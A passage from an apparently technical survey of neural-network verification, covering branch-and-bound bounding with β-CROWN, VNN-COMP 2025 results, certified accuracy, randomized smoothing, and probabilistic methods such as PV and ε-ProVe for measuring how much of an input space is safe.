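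Earlier verifiers mostly computed these bounds with linear programming, which finds the best possible bound for a fixed set of ranges [l, u]. Gradient ascent doesn't guarantee the best bound for fixed ranges, but it can find a tighter bound because the ranges of later units also depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Better slopes narrow those ranges, which in turn gives better lines. A linear program can't adjust the ranges, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. Xu and colleagues also report that their method is ten to a hundred times as fast as linear programming.

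### Branch and bound

If the bound is still negative, the program uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into a part where the unit is on and a part where it is off. In each part the unit is linear, so its gap disappears. The program bounds both parts, closes any part whose bound is zero or more, and splits the others again.

The triangle network from the first section, y = |a − b| + |b − c| + |a − c|, shows how this works. The straight lines alone gave y ≤ 3, which was not enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. Splitting on the sign of a difference fixes both units of that pair. The first three splits go as follows:

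| Part | Upper limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cube | 3 | split on a − b |
| a ≥ b | 3 | split on b − c |
| a ≥ b and b ≥ c | 2 | closed |
| a ≥ b and b < c | 3 | split on a − c |
| a ≥ b, b < c and a ≥ c | 2 | closed |
| a ≥ b, b < c and a < c | 2 | closed |
| a < b | 3 | open |

Two more splits close the other half in the same way and complete the proof.

A split also adds information about the inputs, which simple bound propagation ignores. In the part where a ≥ b, a − b can't be negative, but simple propagation still uses its minimum over the whole square, −1. The β in the program's name refers to a correction for this. If z ≥ 0 throughout a part and β ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the margin f can't raise it, so a lower bound on f − βz is also a lower bound on f. With f = z = a − b and β = 1, the bound rises from −1 to the correct value, 0.

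The correction also helps with contradictory splits, which can make a fast bounding method incomplete. Suppose one split requires a − b ≥ 0.1 and another requires b − a ≥ 0.1. Subtracting β times both excesses, (a − b − 0.1) and (b − a − 0.1), adds 0.2β to the margin. The bound therefore grows without limit as β increases, and the verifier can close the impossible part. Xu and colleagues' earlier version had to solve a linear program in such cases.

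The method is fast because it bounds many parts at once. Xu and colleagues sent 200 to 400 parts at a time to a graphics processor (GPU). They compared their program with BaBSR, which bounds its parts by linear programming, on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the easiest set of questions, BaBSR explored an average of 585 parts in 523 seconds, or about 0.9 seconds per part. The new program explored an average of 2,589 parts in 12 seconds, or about 5 milliseconds per part. On a deeper network, the share of questions still open after an hour fell from 54% to 1.6%.

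### What a stopped run leaves

If the search on the triangle network stops after the three splits in the table, it leaves open whether y ≤ 2.5 everywhere, but two results remain valid.

The first is the bound over the whole cube. Every point lies in some part, so the loosest bound among the parts holds everywhere, and the run has proved y ≤ 3. For an image classifier, the corresponding bound is the smallest lower bound on the margin among the parts. If a child's bound is looser than its parent's, the program can keep the parent's, so the overall bound never loosens as the search continues. Bounds of this kind are called anytime bounds.

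A stopped run therefore always proves a weaker specification. How useful this is depends on what the output means. A proof that the wrong label's score never exceeds the right label's by more than 0.3 doesn't guarantee that the classifier chooses the right label. But one benchmark in the competition uses networks that plan the operation of a power grid, and tests whether the worst violation of a physical constraint stays within a tolerance. A proof for a slightly larger tolerance could still be useful to an engineer.

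The second result is the list of closed parts. In the example, the search has proved that no violation exists where a ≥ b, which is half of the cube. The overall bound doesn't show this progress, because it was 3 at the start and is still 3. A verifier that reports only the bound therefore discards the closed parts.

### Why closed parts are hard to measure

If a search splits the inputs, each part is a box, and its share of the whole region can be computed by multiplying side lengths. Splitting on units produces parts that are much harder to describe. A unit in the first layer switches along a plane, so it cuts the box into two pieces with a slanted face, and many such cuts produce a many-faced shape in thousands of dimensions. A deeper unit's boundary bends wherever an earlier unit switches, and the inputs that turn the deeper unit on may form several separate pieces.

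You can't infer a part's size from the number of splits either. In the triangle network, the part with a ≥ b and b ≥ c took two splits and two other closed parts took three, but each contains exactly one sixth of the cube because each corresponds to one of the six possible orders of a, b and c. If every split had halved the region, the first part would contain a quarter of the cube and the other two an eighth each.

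We can easily check whether a picture belongs to a closed part by running the network on it and noting which units are on. Sampling random pictures from the box can therefore give an estimate of the closed share, with a stated confidence. Computing the exact share requires parts with a simple shape, which is why methods that measure safe regions usually split the inputs.

### A bracket around the safe radius

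An unfinished analysis can also give a partial result if the program searches for the largest ε at which a picture is safe, instead of checking one fixed ε. Each proof raises the lower bound on this value, and each counterexample lowers the upper bound. If the network is safe at 0.02 and has a violation at 0.04, the program tries 0.03 next. A check that times out leaves the bounds unchanged, and both bounds are correct whenever the search stops.

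The verifier must solve many similar queries, and Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, save time by reusing results from earlier ones. When their verifier closes a part at some ε, it stores the combination of on/off settings that defines the part. It can then skip that combination at any smaller ε, because the smaller box lies inside the one already checked. It can't do this at a larger ε, because the larger box contains new inputs.

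The experiment used a small network and 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each search aimed for a bracket no wider than 0.001. Reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of finished searches from 160 to 185. Even on this small network, more than 800 searches ended with a bracket wider than that, with or without reuse.

The same idea worked better for splitting input boxes. On 491 questions about a spacecraft docking controller with four state variables, average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. For each smaller box, the verifier could use everything it had learned about the larger box around it.

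### Closing in on the worst margin from both sides

An upper bound on the worst margin helps to tell whether a negative lower bound reflects a real violation or is just loose. The margin at any picture in the box is an upper bound, because the worst margin can't be higher.

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) combines β-CROWN's lower bounds with a new way of finding low-margin pictures. It represents each unstable ReLU by two nonnegative numbers p and q, with z = p − q and pq = 0. At least one of them must be 0, so p equals ReLU(z). If z = 3, p is 3 and q is 0, and if z = −2, p is 0 and q is 2. This turns the search for the picture with the smallest margin into a smooth optimisation problem, with no separate on and off cases. The solver may miss that picture, but any picture it finds is a real input, apart from a tiny numerical tolerance, so its margin is a valid upper limit on the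 smallest margin.

The program stops when the two limits are within a chosen tolerance, when the lower one becomes positive (a proof), or when the upper one becomes negative (a counterexample). If it stops with a lower limit of −0.02 and an upper limit of 0.01, it has shown that the network has almost no margin in that box. This doesn't answer the yes/no question, but it may be all a user needs to know.

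On ten MNIST pictures with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the measured upper limits were on average 0.43 above the true worst margin, while α-CROWN's lower bounds, computed without splitting, were 35.5 below it. Most of the remaining gap therefore comes from the lower side. The new method can't replace α-CROWN, because an upper limit can't prove safety. An exact solver took an average of 161 seconds on these pictures, and the new upper limits took 1.4 seconds.

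Li and colleagues also compared their limits with those from PGD, the usual gradient-based search for adversarial examples. On 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with changes of up to 0.01, they report an upper limit from PGD in only 21% of cases, because they treat a failed attack as giving no limit. This understates PGD's results, since the margin at any picture it tried is a valid upper limit.

The paper's printed algorithm also contains a mistake that would matter in practice. It updates the overall lower bound with the highest bound among the new parts, but only the lowest bound over all the parts is valid for the whole box. Using the highest would certify every part even if only one were safe.

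### The order of the search

At each step, a search chooses which open part to work on next and which unit to split there. If the property holds and the splits stay the same, the order of the parts doesn't affect the total work, because every part has to close eventually. The order matters when a violation exists, since a good order finds it sooner, and when the search may stop early. Splitting the part with the lowest bound is the only way to raise the overall bound. Working first on parts that are nearly closed would leave more of them proved but a worse overall bound. Li and colleagues follow the usual rule of choosing parts by their lower bounds.

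Which unit the verifier splits affects the total work in every case. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the split with the largest estimate. Xu and colleagues compared it with a verifier that chooses splits with a trained neural network and also bounds its parts by linear programming. On the easiest CIFAR-10 questions, the learned rule cut the average number of branches from 585 to 301 and the time from 523 to 313 seconds. Xu and colleagues' own program saved far more time by combining BaBSR's simple rule with faster bounds, and took 12 seconds.

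E-Globe uses the lowest-margin picture found so far to guide its splits. It records which units are on for that picture and favors splits that match this pattern, so that the search reaches the low-margin region sooner. Li and colleagues show, for a single hard picture, that the lower bound rose faster than with the standard rule, most clearly after about 200 rounds. How much the method helps on other problems is unknown.

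### The 2025 competition

The yearly competition shows how often the best verifiers finish. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The organisers used 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the teams had voted for, and 9 extended ones. The six-hour cap that set the time limit for ACAS Xu applies to every benchmark. A correct answer scores 10 points, an unknown scores none and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a team's score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. Partial results, such as a bound on the margin, score nothing.

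Kaulen and colleagues give the following results for α,β-CROWN, which came first:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CORA (digits and photographs) | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6–1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
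| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| ViT (photographs) | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

In the regular track as a whole, α,β-CROWN answered 2,575 of about 2,700 questions. Every question that it left open concerned an image classifier.

Whether a question goes unsolved depends on more than the network's size. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change. The ViT networks are far smaller, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62.5% of the questions about them. They are transformers, which have several kinds of nonlinear step besides the ReLU, and each kind needs its own enclosing lines.

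The percentages also depend on which questions the benchmarks include. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks, and removed every picture that a basic version of its method could verify. The solved share therefore describes performance on the harder pictures, not on a random sample. The time limit for these questions was 100 seconds, and the verifier might have settled more of them with a longer limit.

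Some of the reported proofs are wrong. α,β-CROWN found the planted violation in all 50 SoundnessBench questions, so the 12 proofs reported by NeuralSAT, the runner-up, and the 18 reported by another tool, CORA, are false. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 questions, but α,β-CROWN found violations for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must be false. These errors may come from a method that NNV's developers had added for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

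The organisers scored the results twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when rerun. The second allowed a deviation of one millionth, because rounding made some counterexamples work on one machine but not another. Under the first scoring, NNV had no recorded errors on CIFAR-100 and ranked first, even though α,β-CROWN received credit for its 29 counterexamples. Under the second, NNV was penalised for 19 answers and ranked last. NeuralSAT's error count also rose by 12 and CORA's by 18, matching the number of false proofs each gave on SoundnessBench. Neither scoring recorded any errors for α,β-CROWN.

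The 2026 competition should provide newer figures. Its results are scheduled for presentation in Lisbon on 24–25 July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

### Certified accuracy

Researchers often summarise local proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change of at most ε alters the label.

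Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. A verifier proves 700 of these robust, finds counterexamples for 150 and runs out of time on 100. The certified accuracy is 70%, and the true share of pictures that are both correctly labelled and robust is between 70% and 80%, depending on how many of the 100 unresolved pictures are robust. Reporting only the 70% doesn't overstate robustness, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining pictures failed and how many timed out. A better verifier could raise the figure without changing the network.

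The number is a count of separate proofs, each for one small box. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and ε = 1/255, a box covers at most about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible pictures. Most of the remaining space is noise that no camera would produce, so this fraction isn't alarming in itself. But a new photograph will differ from every test picture by more than one brightness step in many pixels, so it will also lie outside all the boxes, and none of the 700 proofs will apply to it.

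Certified accuracy can still support a statistical claim about new pictures. If the test pictures are a random sample of the pictures the network will be used on, the verifier would also succeed on roughly 70% of new ones, plus or minus 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This claim fails if the new pictures come from another source, such as a different camera. One can also run the verifier on each new picture. A successful run proves that small changes don't alter the label, but not that the label is right.

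A proof for changes in pixel values also does not cover other everyday changes. If a camera moves slightly, many pixels near the edges of objects change by far more than 1/255. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movement directly, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing network without analysing the network's weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). To label a picture x, the new classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the label that the network gives most often over all such noisy copies.

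Suppose the network gives the top label to a share of at least p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then the smoothed classifier's label stays the same for every picture within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance is the ordinary straight-line one, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

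The formula comes from the worst case, the network for which the share falls fastest as x moves. In this network, a plane separates the inputs with the top label from all the others, and x moves straight towards it. If x starts σt from the plane, the share starts at p = Φ(t). It falls to one half when x reaches the plane, after a move of σt = σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other network with the same p, the top label stays the same over at least this distance.

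Nobody can compute p exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. A small first sample is used to pick the label, and a second one to estimate its share. If all 1,000 noisy copies in the second sample get this label, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.25, this gives R ≈ 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get it, R rises only to about 0.95. This guarantee is statistical, with a 0.1% chance of error for each picture, and it applies to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still switch labels after a much smaller change to the picture.

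The method works for a network of any size, because it only has to run the network. But the same radius covers a smaller change per pixel as the number of inputs grows. If each of 3,072 inputs changes by ε, the total distance is about 55ε, so a radius of 0.62 covers changes of up to 0.011 per pixel, or almost three brightness steps. With VGGNet16's 150,528 inputs, it covers less than half a step.

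In 2026, Li and colleagues still list randomized smoothing among the main incomplete methods, though they group it with heuristic searches such as PGD. That grouping understates what smoothing guarantees, since a smoothing radius is backed by a theorem and a stated confidence, while a failed PGD attack proves nothing. None of the seven tools ranked in the 2025 competition uses smoothing. The competition requires results about the network itself, which a certificate for the smoothed classifier would not provide.

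## Measuring how much of the input space is safe

A verifier stops at its first counterexample, because one violation is enough to answer a yes/no question. It therefore gives the same answer for a network that fails in one small region of inputs as for one that fails in many large regions. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, point out that a yes/no answer can't be used to compare two networks that both have violations.

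Networks that fail the same yes/no check can violate the property on very different shares of the input space. Reluplex found violations of property 2 in 35 of 36 ACAS Xu networks. For three of these networks, Boetius and colleagues list the share of the property's input region that violates it as 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.20%, so the largest share is about 15 times the smallest.

Measuring the safe share of the input space requires a probability distribution over the inputs. The safe share p is the probability that an input x drawn from this distribution satisfies g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0. If every point of a box is equally likely, p is the fraction of the box's volume that is safe.

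### Why exact counting is hard

The complexity class #P (read "sharp P") contains counting problems, which ask how many certificates there are for a "yes" answer, whereas NP problems ask only whether one exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. It is therefore also at least as hard as every problem in NP, because knowing the number of certificates is enough to tell whether there are any.

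If we allow only inputs of 0 and 1 in the 3-SAT encoding from the first section, the inputs that meet the network's constraint are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. Counting those inputs therefore solves the counting version of 3-SAT, which is #P-hard. Marzari and three co-authors proved in an earlier paper that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-hard in general. Listing all the safe regions exactly is at least as hard, because adding up their volumes gives the total safe volume.

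Marzari and colleagues add that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the safe volume to within a constant factor. A formula with no satisfying assignment has a count of 0, and every multiple of 0 is 0, so such an algorithm would have to return exactly 0 for these formulas and a nonzero number for all others. It would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

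Estimating the safe share of inputs to within a fixed number of percentage points is much easier. Testing a million random inputs gives an estimate within about 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, however hard the network is to verify. But this estimate can't distinguish a network with no violations from one that fails on a billionth of its inputs.

### Closing in from both sides

The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, called PV, gives limits on p that hold with certainty:

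1. Start with the whole input box, a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on g over the box, using straight lines around each nonlinear unit.
3. If the lower bound is zero or more, the whole box is safe, so add its probability to the lower limit. If the upper bound is negative, the whole box violates the specification, so subtract its probability from the upper limit.
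4. If neither holds, cut the box in two along one input and keep both halves.
5. Go on to the most probable box that is still unresolved.

The last rule makes sense because settling the most probable box with a bound would narrow the gap between the limits the most. In practice, the program processes a batch of boxes at once.

We can try this on the two-unit network, y = h1 + h2, which equals |a − b|. Suppose the specification is y ≤ 0.6 and a and b are uniform on the unit square. The violating inputs form two triangles in opposite corners, each with two sides of length 0.4, so their total area is 0.16 and the true safe share is 0.84. For simplicity, the table uses interval arithmetic on regular grids.

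| Grid | Safe boxes | Violating boxes | Unresolved boxes | Limits on the safe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.625 to 1 |
| 8 × 8 | 44 | 6 | 14 | 0.688 to 0.906 |
| 16 × 16 | 200 | 30 | 26 | 0.781 to 0.883 |
| 32 × 32 | 842 | 132 | 50 | 0.822 to 0.871 |

The unresolved boxes all lie along the two lines where |a − b| = 0.6. A program that starts with the whole square and splits only the unresolved boxes into quarters reaches the limits in the last row after bounding 205 boxes instead of 1,024.

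### Why the limits are valid, and when they meet

The soundness proof takes a few lines. Let S be the union of all boxes proved safe so far, and V the union of all boxes proved to violate the specification. Every point of S is safe, so P(S) ≤ p. Every point of V violates the specification, so P(V) ≤ 1 − p. Together,

P(S) ≤ p ≤ 1 − P(V).

The boxes don't overlap, so the program can compute P(S) and P(V) by adding up the probabilities of the boxes in each set. S and V only grow, so P(S) and P(V) give anytime bounds. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that the program also has to allow for rounding errors when it computes these probabilities, but leave that to later work.

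Whether the limits converge to p depends on how the program bounds g and splits boxes. The gap between the bounds on g must shrink to zero as a box shrinks to a point, as it does with interval arithmetic and the straight-line method. The program must also eventually return to every unresolved box of positive probability and keep splitting along every input, so that no box stays wide in any direction forever.

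The last condition, on the network, is that inputs where g is exactly 0 have probability zero. A ReLU network can be constant over a whole region, and if g is 0 there, the lower bound may approach 0 from below without ever reaching it. Requiring g ≥ ε for a tiny positive ε usually removes the problem.

The rule that worked best in the experiments doesn't meet the condition on splitting, because it may go indefinitely without splitting some input. It uses interval arithmetic to estimate which cut would improve the bounds most. Boetius and colleagues used this rule in the runs they report, so their completeness theorem doesn't cover those runs, though their soundness proof does. A variant that cuts the longest side at every k-th level meets the condition and performed about as well.

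### Fairness as a ratio of probabilities

Some specifications combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, compares how often people in two groups get a favourable decision, such as a loan:

P(yes | disadvantaged group) / P(yes | advantaged group) ≥ 0.8.

PV bounds each probability separately, then uses interval arithmetic to bound their ratio. Suppose the first probability lies between 0.30 and 0.34 and the second between 0.36 and 0.40. The ratio is then between 0.75 and 0.94, which is inconclusive because the range includes the 0.8 threshold. If more splitting narrows the ranges to 0.31–0.33 and 0.37–0.38, the ratio is at least 0.81 and the network passes. The program can then stop before either probability is known precisely, but it would never stop if the true ratio were exactly 0.8.

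Boetius and colleagues compared PV with FairSquare, an earlier fairness verifier, on tiny networks with two or three inputs and one or two hidden units. PV solved four more problems than FairSquare within 15 minutes. On the problems both tools solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare took 44 seconds.

### Results on ACAS Xu

The next comparison was with SpaceScanner, which divides the input space into general polyhedra instead of boxes. The task was to bound the probability of each of the five possible pieces of advice when an encounter changes slightly at random. Over 125 problems, PV took 21 seconds on average and at most 209. SpaceScanner's reported mean was 33 minutes, on faster hardware.

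This isn't a strict head-to-head test because SpaceScanner's code is not public. Boetius and colleagues relied on its published running time and drew their own 25 reference encounters at random. Only two of the five inputs varied in each problem, which makes the problems much easier for a method that splits the input space.

All five inputs vary in the measurements of property 2. The table gives PV's limits on the violating share after different running times. It also gives the exact share, which another program, ProVe_SLR, took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours to compute.

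| Time | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact share | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |

Every pair of limits is a usable partial result. After one minute, for example, PV has proved that at least 97.7% of the region is safe for network 4,3. After an hour, it has also proved that network 4,9 has a smaller violating share than the other two, since the ranges no longer overlap.

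### Where MiniACSIncome defeats the method

Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark, MiniACSIncome, to find PV's limits. It uses United States census data, and its networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its eight versions use between one and eight facts about a person, such as sex, age, education and weekly working hours. The task is to check whether the network satisfies demographic parity between the sexes. For the input distribution, the researchers fitted a Bayesian network, which models how the variables depend on each other, to the data.

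All the variables are discrete, so one could also run the network on every possible input. There are 2 inputs in the smallest version, 38,000 with four variables and 2.4 billion with eight. Trying them all was faster than PV for up to three variables. With more variables, PV was faster. It solved the version with seven in less than half an hour but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

The network it failed on has only ten hidden units. Networks with four inputs and up to 10,000 units took about as long to analyze as small ones, although this may be because the larger networks were no more accurate and so may not have had a more complicated boundary. For a method that divides the input space, the number of inputs matters far more than the number of units.

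### Trusting a sample inside each box

Marzari and colleagues' method, ε-ProVe, also cuts the input space into boxes, but classifies each box by sampling instead of by proof. It runs the network on n random points in a box and records the lowest and highest values of g. It reports the box as safe if the lowest value is zero or more, and as unsafe if the highest is negative. Otherwise it cuts the box in two, or discards it if it has already reached the minimum size, ε.

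The sample's lowest value is usually above the true minimum, so this is the opposite of a sound bound. What it does support is a statistical guarantee, which follows from a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1942 and generalises the first section's example with 300 random points. If less than a share R of the box is safe, n independent points all pass with a probability below Rⁿ. When all n do pass, one can therefore claim that at least a share R is safe, with confidence

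α = 1 − Rⁿ.

For R = 0.99 and α = 0.95, we need 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 samples. This number doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network.

A box reported as safe may still contain violations. For example, if the box is the whole unit square and the specification is y ≤ 0.95, the violating corners cover 0.25% of the area, so 299 random points all miss them with a probability of 0.9975²⁹⁹, or 47%. ε-ProVe would therefore report the square as safe in almost half of all runs, even though the corner a = 1, b = 0 violates the specification. The guarantee is still correct, because more than 99% of the square is safe.

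### How confidence combines over many boxes

When each box has a confidence of 95%, the confidence for the whole list is lower. If each of 100 separate guarantees has a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that all of them hold is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. To get 95% for all 100 together, each needs a confidence of 0.95^(1/100), which takes 754 samples per box instead of 299. The increase is modest because the number of samples needed per box grows only with the logarithm of the number of boxes.

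Marzari and colleagues' theorem includes this correction, but only requires the number of boxes to be at least the number that the program returns as safe or as unsafe, whichever is larger. The correction should use the number of boxes that the program tests. Suppose it tests 1,000 boxes, and slightly more than 1% of each violates the specification. With 299 samples per box, about 50 boxes pass by chance, and the program reports them as safe although the guarantee is false for all of them.

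The mistake makes little difference to their experiments, which used 3,500 samples per box, R = 99.5% and a target confidence of 99.9%. A box that falls short of R has at most a 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ probability of passing. The program made at most 18 cuts in succession, so it tested at most 524,287 boxes. With that many boxes, the combined confidence is 98.7%, and taking about 4,000 samples per box would raise it to 99.9%.

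### What ε-ProVe found

Marzari and colleagues compared the share of the input space that ε-ProVe reported as safe with exact counts where exact counting was feasible, and otherwise with an estimate from a million random points.

| Network | Inputs | ε-ProVe | Time | Comparison | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact) | 234 min |
| Second test network | 2 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact) | 196 min |
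| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (sample) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 2,1, property 2 | 5 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (sample) | 0.6 s |

Over the full set of networks, the result was on average 1.27% below the comparison value. The plain sample is faster and more accurate for estimating the share alone. For the three ACAS Xu networks in the previous section's table of limits, the sample gives violating shares of 1.44%, 0.15% and 2.26%, very close to the exact values. But ε-ProVe also shows *where* the safe boxes are, so engineers can, for example, retrain the network on the remaining regions.

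Strictly, the guaranteed safe share is R times the area of the returned boxes, which is 96.98% in the last row rather than 97.47%. This difference of about half a percentage point is large compared with the true violating share of 0.75%.

Marzari and colleagues also ran an exact counter on each of the 252 boxes returned for another two-input network. It found violations in two boxes, covering 0.031% of one and 0.049% of the other. The paper gives the permitted rate as 0.05%, but R = 99.5% permits 0.5%, so both boxes were much further inside the limit than the paper suggests.

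PV gave a tighter upper limit than ε-ProVe in less time on 13 of 36 ACAS Xu networks. ε-ProVe was therefore still competitive on most of the networks, but its guarantee is weaker than PV's, whose limits are certain.

### Proving slanted pieces

A box that contains both safe and unsafe points adds nothing to PV's limits until the program splits it further. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) can identify part of such a box as safe without splitting it. It uses the linear function A·x + c from the previous section, which never exceeds g. Every point in the box where A·x + c ≥ 0 is therefore safe, and these points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. PREMAP returns the safe set as a union of polytopes that don't overlap.

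On the two-unit network with y ≤ 0.6, four boxes are enough to find the exact safe share. Where a and b are both below 0.5, or both above it, the upper lines add up to y ≤ 0.5, so these two boxes are safe. Where a ≥ 0.5 and b ≤ 0.5, the first unit is on and the second is off, so y = a − b exactly, and the polytope a − b ≤ 0.6 covers 68% of the box. The fourth box is its mirror image. The safe share is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.84. Plain intervals with 1,024 boxes only narrowed it to between 0.822 and 0.871.

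PREMAP also chooses its lines differently from an ordinary verifier, adjusting their slopes to maximise the volume of the polytope. Let g = ReLU(z) − 0.25, with z uniform between −1 and 1, where the lower line αz can have any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives g ≥ −0.25 everywhere. A slope of 1 gives g ≥ z − 0.25, which can be as low as −1.25. A verifier that maximises the worst-case bound would choose the first line, but that line doesn't prove any point safe. The second proves every z ≥ 0.25 safe, which is 37.5% of the range and includes every safe point.

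This helps most when an ordinary verifier can only return a counterexample. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a network assigns each position in a square to one of four parking lots. It may mislabel a thin strip along the edge of the first lot, which violates the requirement that it label every position there correctly. PREMAP can still prove that the network labels at least 90% of the lot correctly. It uses random samples to decide where to split, but the proof doesn't depend on them. It can also compute a union of polytopes that *contains* the safe set, which gives an upper limit on the safe share.

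Zhang and colleagues report that better rules for choosing which input to cut reduced computing time to 49.7% of what their earlier version needed for the same precision. They also added a correction, like the β term in the previous section, that lets each polytope use information from earlier splits on units. On a handwritten-digit task, this improved precision by up to 58.6%.

### How the number of pieces grows

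In the grid example, each halving of the boxes' sides roughly doubled the number of unresolved boxes, from 6 to 14, 26 and 50, and roughly halved their total area, because the boundary between safe and violating inputs is a line. With d inputs, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so halving the unresolved volume takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes along the boundary: 16 times as many with five inputs, 128 times with eight and 2⁷⁸³ times for a 28-by-28 image. This estimate assumes the boundary depends on all the inputs.

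PV's results on ACAS Xu fit this fairly well. For networks with five inputs, the gap should shrink with the fourth root of the computing time, so going from one minute to one hour should narrow it by a factor of 2.8. The measured factors were 2.6 for two of the networks and 7.4 for network 4,9, which has by far the smallest violating share. At the predicted rate, halving the gap that remains after one hour would take a run of about 16 hours.

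Random sampling doesn't slow down in this way, because its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, however many inputs there are. Boxes converge faster than sampling with two inputs, at the same rate with three, and more slowly with more than three.

Sampling inside boxes doesn't fully avoid the problem. Marzari and colleagues also prove that ε-ProVe finds at least a share ((k − 2)/k)^d of the safe volume if the safe set can be divided into boxes with sides of at least kε. For k = 10, this share is 64% with two inputs and 0.7% with the robot's 22. The theorem requires R > 1 − ε^d, because otherwise the search could miss a small safe pocket inside a box whose samples all fail. With R = 99.5% and five inputs, ε would have to be above 0.34 of the full range, which leaves k no higher than 2 and makes the guaranteed share zero. This theorem doesn't explain the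 good results in the table.

Choosing better places to cut the input space can greatly reduce the number of boxes needed. Jingyang Li's *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then fits regression trees to decide where to cut. The method still gives a guaranteed range for the safe share, and the paper reports a clear improvement over earlier methods on ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller.

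Another approach is to split on the units, as the best verifiers do for images. The MiniACSIncome network that PV could not finish has ten units, so it has at most 1,024 on/off patterns, compared with 2.4 billion inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) gives the first method of this kind for probabilities. On the two-unit network, splitting on both units gives the exact safe share. Where a > b, the safe part is the triangle minus its far corner, with an area of 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42. The other half has the same safe area, so the total is 0.84. Contradictory combinations of unit states can trap an ordinary verifier, but they are harmless here because their probability is zero.

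The slanted parts that such splits produce are hard to measure, as in the previous section. For Wang and Tsiotras, this is easiest when the inputs follow a normal distribution, because weighted sums of them are then normal too. For other distributions they suggest numerical integration or random sampling, though with sampling the limits hold only with some stated confidence. They report that the method consistently beats earlier ones when the number of inputs is medium or large, including on classifiers for digits and small photographs.

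### What the share depends on

These figures all depend on the assumed distribution. For example, if a is always above 0.8 and b is always below 0.2, the two-unit network's safe share falls from 84% to 0%.

The proved boxes don't depend on the distribution, though, so a list of them is more useful than the percentage alone. Suppose we learn later that a is uniform between 0.5 and 1, and b between 0 and 0.5. We can reuse the 16 × 16 grid and add up the new probabilities without running the verifier again. The limits on the safe share become 0.563 and 0.766, and the true share is 0.68. More splitting in that quarter would now be worthwhile.

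PV also needs a formula for the probability that an input falls in a given box. Many distributions have one, including Bayesian networks and, after a change of variables, normal distributions with correlated inputs. No such formula exists for the photographs that a camera will take, whereas a language model assigns a probability to each of its possible responses. For images, researchers can use a uniform distribution over a small box around one picture, but this describes random noise in the pixels. The ACAS Xu figures likewise treat all encounters in the region as equally likely, and there is no reason to expect this of real air traffic.

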